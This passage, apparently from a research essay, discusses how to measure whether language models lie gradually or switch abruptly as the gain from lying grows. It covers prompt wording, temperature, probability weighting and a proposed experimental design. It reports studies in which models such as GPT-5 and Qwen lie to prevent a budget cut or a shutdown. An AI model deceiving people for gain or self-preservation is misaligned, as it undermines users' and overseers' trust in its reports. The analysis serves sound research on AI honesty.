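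### Steepness within wordings and thresholds between them

Real models will probably fall somewhere between these extremes, so the experimenter needs to measure both the steepness within wordings and the differences between them. One way is to fit a logistic curve with a separate threshold for each wording w:

lying rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(G − t_w))).

t_w is the gain at which the model lies half the time under that wording, and k is the steepness. With no risk of being caught, this is the earlier logistic formula with a different lying cost for each wording.

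The thresholds have a standard deviation, s, in dollars. To compare it with k, imagine a model that draws a new threshold in every run and lies whenever the gain exceeds it. If the draws follow a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of about 1.8/k, the lying rate follows exactly the curve above. The share of the total variation that comes from wording is therefore

s² / (s² + 3.3/k²).

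In the example, the switching model's thresholds run from $1 to $10, so s is about 3. If k is 10, wording accounts for more than 99 percent of the variation. Another model could have k = 0.6 and thresholds that differ by only about $0.30. Its average curve would be almost the same, but wording would account for about 1 percent of the variation.

If every wording jumps from no lies to all lies between two neighbouring doses, the fit can give only a lower limit for k. Some wordings may produce no lies at any gain tested, which leaves their thresholds unknown.

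Wordings may also differ in steepness. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), pairs of models played a game at ten payoff scales. For every model, the gap between the highest and lowest cooperation rates across those scales was about twice as large in some prompt languages as in others. The Arabic and Chinese prompts also described the objective differently, so the instructions, rather than the language, may be the cause. In either case, giving each wording its own steepness parameter k is safer.

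### Temperature and written reasoning

The temperature setting can make a gradual response look like a switch. Before a model picks a word, it gives every candidate a score. If the choice between truth and lie depends on one word, and d is the score for the lie minus the score for the truth, then at temperature T

chance of lying = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the scores as a measure of how much the model values each option, and the temperature as the amount of randomness added to the choice. Dividing by a smaller T magnifies any difference in score. In this invented example, a model's chance of lying rises gently with the gain at temperature 1:

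| Gain | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 30% | 16% | under 1% | 0% |
| $2 | 45% | 40% | 12% | 0% |
| $3 | 55% | 60% | 88% | 100% |
| $4 | 70% | 84% | over 99% | 100% |

The test with separate thresholds can't work at temperature zero, because every wording must then produce a step. Marioriyad and colleagues ran the shutdown experiment with Twenty Questions at temperature zero, and Qwen lied for 42 percent of the object lists. Its underlying chance of lying might have been near 0 for some lists and near 100 percent for others, or might have ranged only from 45 to 55 percent.

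Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reviewed twelve published studies and found that three used a sampling temperature of 0 and five used 1. When the answer is a single word, experimenters can remove the effect of temperature by reading the model's probabilities directly, as Yuan and colleagues did, or by multiplying the curve's slope k by the temperature T before comparing results.

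Neither remedy is enough when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Yuan and colleagues found that once Gemma 3 27B had written its reasoning, it gave its final recommendation a probability above 0.9. But when they sampled five separate pieces of reasoning for each dilemma at temperature 1, many recommendations to deceive became honest. Most of the randomness therefore came from the written reasoning.

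If a model reasons before answering, a lying rate of 40 percent may mean that 40 percent of its runs produce reasoning that ends in a nearly certain lie. The rate for even one prompt would then be an average of switches. But if the reasoning varies at random, a model that switches at a different gain in every run has the same lying rates as one whose probability of lying changes gradually with the gain. Experimenters can tell the two apart only if they can hold fixed whatever changes the gain at which the model switches. They can easily fix the wording of the prompt, and they can fix part of the reasoning by copying it into several runs and letting the model continue from there.

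Models seem unable to mix their answers deliberately. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and ran each probability 100 times. When the requested probability was 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 percent of runs. All eight models tested almost always answered "0" when the requested probability was below 50 percent and "1" when it was above. Raising Gemini's temperature to 2, the maximum, made almost no difference.

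In a more realistic task, five models had to assign a fragment of genetic material to one of two genes. They correctly reasoned that they should choose gene A 40 percent of the time, then almost always chose B. So if GPT-5 lied in 40 percent of runs in the budget experiment, its reasoning probably reached different conclusions in different runs, rather than concluding each time that it should lie 40 percent of the time.

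### The budget experiment on a log-odds scale

A logistic curve becomes a straight line, with slope k, if we replace each lying rate by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the rate divided by one minus the rate. These are GPT-5's results when it could lie to prevent a budget cut, with 95 percent intervals for 50 runs:

| Cut | Lying rate | Interval | Log-odds | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
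| $1 million | 28% | 17 to 42% | −0.94 | −1.55 to −0.34 |
| $1.5 million | 40% | 28 to 54% | −0.41 | −0.96 to 0.15 |
| $2 million | 44% | 31 to 58% | −0.24 | −0.79 to 0.31 |
| $2.5 million | 60% | 46 to 72% | 0.41 | −0.15 to 0.96 |
| $3 million | 64% | 50 to 76% | 0.58 | 0.01 to 1.15 |

A straight line fits well, passing within 4 percentage points of every observed rate. Its slope is about 0.77 per $1 million, with an interval from 0.39 to 1.14, so the odds of a lie roughly double with each extra million dollars at stake.

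The data rule out a constant lying rate. If the true rate were the same at all five amounts, differences this large would occur about once in 700 experiments. The data also rule out a switch from never lying to always lying, because GPT-5 lied in some trials and not in others at every amount.

The results don't rule out a partial switch. If the true rate were 37 percent for cuts of up to $2 million and 62 percent for larger ones, with no slope on either side of the jump, chance would produce deviations at least as large as the observed ones in more than a third of experiments. The straight line fits somewhat better, but five points with 50 runs each are too few to distinguish the two patterns.

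The line also fails at zero gain, when the budget isn't going to change. It predicts lies in about 16 percent of those runs, with a 95 percent range that starts at 8 percent. GPT-5 told no lies in 50 such runs, which suggests a true rate below about 7 percent. Perhaps lying jumps as soon as it has any use, then rises gradually. A curve without a jump is also possible. If the odds of lying grow in proportion to the gain raised to the power 1.4, the formula fits the five rates about as well and predicts no lies at zero gain. Testing cuts of $50,000 or $100,000 would help distinguish these possibilities.

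The researcher apparently used one wording for all 50 runs at each amount. If so, differences between wordings can't explain the intermediate rates, since GPT-5 sometimes lied and sometimes told the truth in response to the same text. This is evidence against the simplest averaging account. But we can't tell from a single scenario whether another wording would give the same slope or move the threshold from about $2.2 million to, say, $1 million or $10 million.

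### How far rewording moves a model's choices

The clearest measurements of how wording shifts a threshold come from a study of inconvenience. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, told six models to manage a user's appointments and to accept or decline money for the user to wait an extra hour. They tested 100 amounts from €0.10 to €1,000, five times each at temperature 1, then fitted a logistic curve to find the amount each model accepted half the time. They repeated this for eleven versions of the prompt. For five of the models, the thresholds had these ranges:

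| Model | Original prompt | Lowest threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €2.49 (first person) | €10.88 (Dutch) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €5.94 (Chinese) | €29.99 (Dutch) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | under €0.10 (reasoning first) | €1.19 (first person) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 (first person or reasoning first) | over €1,000 (Chinese) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €0.55 (reasoning first) | over €1,000 (Dutch or Chinese) |

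Within a single wording of the prompt, most of the models switched sharply from declining to accepting as the sum grew. Averaging over wordings would hide these switches. If GPT-4o switched completely at its threshold for each of the eleven wordings, it would accept €3 under one wording, €5 under three, €7 under eight, €9 under ten and €11 under all of them. Its average acceptance rate would climb from 9 to 27, 73, 91 and 100 percent, which looks much like a graded response.

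Some of the eleven versions changed more than the wording, for instance by specifying an appointment with a doctor or a lawyer. But Cedro and colleagues also found one offer that Gemini accepted or rejected depending on a single space in the prompt, even at temperature zero. The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on a task that didn't involve lying, so it is a better guide to method than to the size of the effect in current models.

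Wording seems to matter most when a decision affects somebody else. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven economic games without changing the payoffs. They fitted a formula that predicted a model's choices from the payoffs under some descriptions, tested it on a new description, and compared it with a formula fitted to that new description.

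The measure of how differently the two formulas perform runs from 0 (identically) to 1. It averaged 0.35 across four small models, which means that no score between 0 and 1 based on the predictions and choices could differ between the formulas by more than 0.35 on average. The measure was only 0.05 in a choice between lotteries, but between 0.46 and 0.53 in games about sharing, trust and contributing to a common pool. Lying to another player is probably more like these games than like a lottery.

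Another figure from the same study suggests a smaller effect. Dong and colleagues found that a formula using both the description and the payoffs explained 7.6 percentage points more of the variation in choices than one using the payoffs alone, or 3.4 points more when the models reasoned first. Reasoning cut the difference between the two formulas by 80 percent in games with an explicit payoff table, but increased it by 21 percent in the ultimatum game.

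There is at least one counterexample, in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025). When the researchers replaced a game's technical instructions with a story about a community project, Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.8 of its 20 tokens instead of 18.7. However, they ran the story version only once, and the model was already giving nearly everything, so it had little room to give more.

Direct evidence on honesty comes from Yuan and colleagues, who paraphrased their dilemmas. The models' recommendations to deceive often became honest under a new wording, while honest ones rarely changed. Adding noise to a model's internal activity had a similar effect, and partly for that reason they conclude that deception is less stable than honesty inside the models.

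The difference in stability may be smaller than it appears, because honest answers were more common overall. Suppose a model recommends deception in 20 percent of runs, whatever the dilemma or wording. A second run would then differ from the first 80 percent of the time if the first answer was deceptive, but only 20 percent of the time if it was honest, purely because of the overall rate. To judge whether a smooth curve is an average of switches, it would be more useful to know how much more often answers change under a new wording than when the same wording is repeated.

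Yuan and colleagues also found that models were more likely to recommend the lie if it was the last option listed. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, some models' deception rates differed widely between English and Chinese prompts, but averaging over models would hide this because the overall rates were similar.

### Whether models use the probabilities they are given

The decision rule assumes that a model takes a stated chance of detection at face value. Recent models can certainly calculate with simple odds. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models chose a gamble over a sure amount, depending on which was worth more on average:

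| Model | Gamble worth more | Gamble worth less | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% | 28% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 9% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 54% | 57% |

GPT-5.2 came close to a perfect switch at the break-even point, with some preference for the sure amount when the two options had equal expected value. But its gambles seem to have offered even odds, since the options counted as equal when the possible gain matched the possible loss, or when the sure amount was half the risky one. The results therefore show that the model can compare amounts, but not that it would treat a 5 percent risk differently from a 25 percent one.

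The models in *Failure to Mix* detected small differences in probability. They gave one answer at 49 percent and the other just above 50 percent, even for word pairs where they otherwise strongly favoured one word. However, a model can read a probability accurately without giving it the right weight.

An older study found that the weight can depend on whether the probability concerns a gain or a loss. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, asked models to choose between gambles and sure amounts, and fitted a standard formula from psychology for the weight w that a player gives to a probability p:

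w = p^φ / (p^φ + (1 − p)^φ)^(1/φ).

The weight equals the probability when φ is 1, but a player with φ below 1 gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Only two of the nine models, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, were consistent enough to analyse. Neither distorted the probability of a gain, but GPT-4 Turbo distorted the probability of a loss more than people do.

A stated risk of being caught is the probability of a loss. With φ = 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, a 5 percent risk has a weight of 16 percent and a 50 percent risk has a weight of 35 percent. A tenfold increase in the stated risk then only slightly more than doubles its weight. A model with this bias might lie at nearly the same rate across that range even if it weighed gain against risk every time. Nobody seems to have fitted this formula to the lies of a current model.

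Describing risk in words adds another uncertainty. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 models to put numbers on eleven expressions of probability. The models ranked the expressions much as people do, but their estimates differed most from people's for "possible". Okamoto and colleagues used "possible" for the middle level of audit risk in their purchasing experiment and translated it as 50 percent.

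### A design that would separate the views

A better experiment would use a reporting game with the true result in the prompt, state every risk as a percentage, and vary gain, penalty and risk independently. It could pair gains of about 10 and 20 with penalties of about 20 and 40, and test each pair at twelve risks: 0, 5, 11, 16, 21, 27, 32, 38, 43, 52, 57 and 68 percent. With a lying cost of 1, the break-even risk is between 18 and 48 percent for all four pairs, so each pair would have at least three tested risks on either side of its break-even risk.

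The experimenter can predict how much a larger penalty will lower the break-even risk, (G − c)/(G + F), without knowing the lying cost c. If the gain G is 10 and the penalty F rises from 20 to 40, the denominator rises from 30 to 50 and the numerator stays the same. The break-even risk should therefore fall by 40 percent under every wording, even if the wordings have very different lying costs.

| What governs lying | Response within one wording | Thresholds in different wordings | Threshold after the penalty doubles |
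|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing by degree | gradual | close together | 40% lower |
| Break-even switch | abrupt | close together | 40% lower |
| Break-even switch with a lying cost that depends on wording | abrupt | far apart | 40% lower in each wording |
| Cue in the prompt | abrupt or flat | depend on which wordings contain the cue | unchanged |
| Rule of honesty | no lies | none | none |

Only the model with wording-dependent lying costs would produce abrupt switches that follow the payoffs but average out to a smooth curve. To identify it, the experimenter needs enough wordings to measure how much the thresholds vary. The standard error of the estimated spread is about 24 percent with ten wordings and about 11 percent with 40. Testing 40 wordings, four combinations and twelve risks, with ten runs of each, takes 19,200 runs per language model, which is feasible with short prompts.

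The wordings should vary the story and sentence structure, keep the rules the same, and list the true and false reports in both orders. Slightly irregular sums are better, because some models in *Cash or Comfort?* abruptly turned down offers of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000. The answer format should stay the same, because Wang, Yao and colleagues found that replacing an open question with multiple choice changed each model's answers in about half of their games.

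Every wording also needs a control in which the payment is the same whatever the model reports. Lying can't increase the payment there, so false reports are errors or responses to a cue. The experimenter should measure evaluation awareness at each dose, since it may grow with the gain.

False statements and omissions should be counted separately. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, the pressure that sharply raised active deception raised passive deception only from 64 to 65 percent. Combining the two would have understated the effect on lying.

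Each dose should normally have its own conversation. When Yang and Zhang asked for two answers in one reply, models used the second to compensate for the first, so a model asked about twelve risks in a row might vary its reports just to balance them. A separate version could let the model learn the risk from past outcomes. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) states the odds in some prompts and lists 20 or 100 outcomes drawn from the same odds in others. For lying, the list would show which past reports an auditor had checked.

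The human comparison should use the same texts. In one group, each participant would see a single risk, as the model does, with about 150 people per risk to keep the margin of error near 8 points. Laske's results suggest that this group would barely respond to the risk. In another group, each participant would answer for all twelve risks, which would give a threshold for each person. The experimenter could then compare how much thresholds vary between people with how much they vary between wordings in one model. Some participants should play for imaginary money, because a difference between paid people and an unpaid model might be due more to the payment than to the model.
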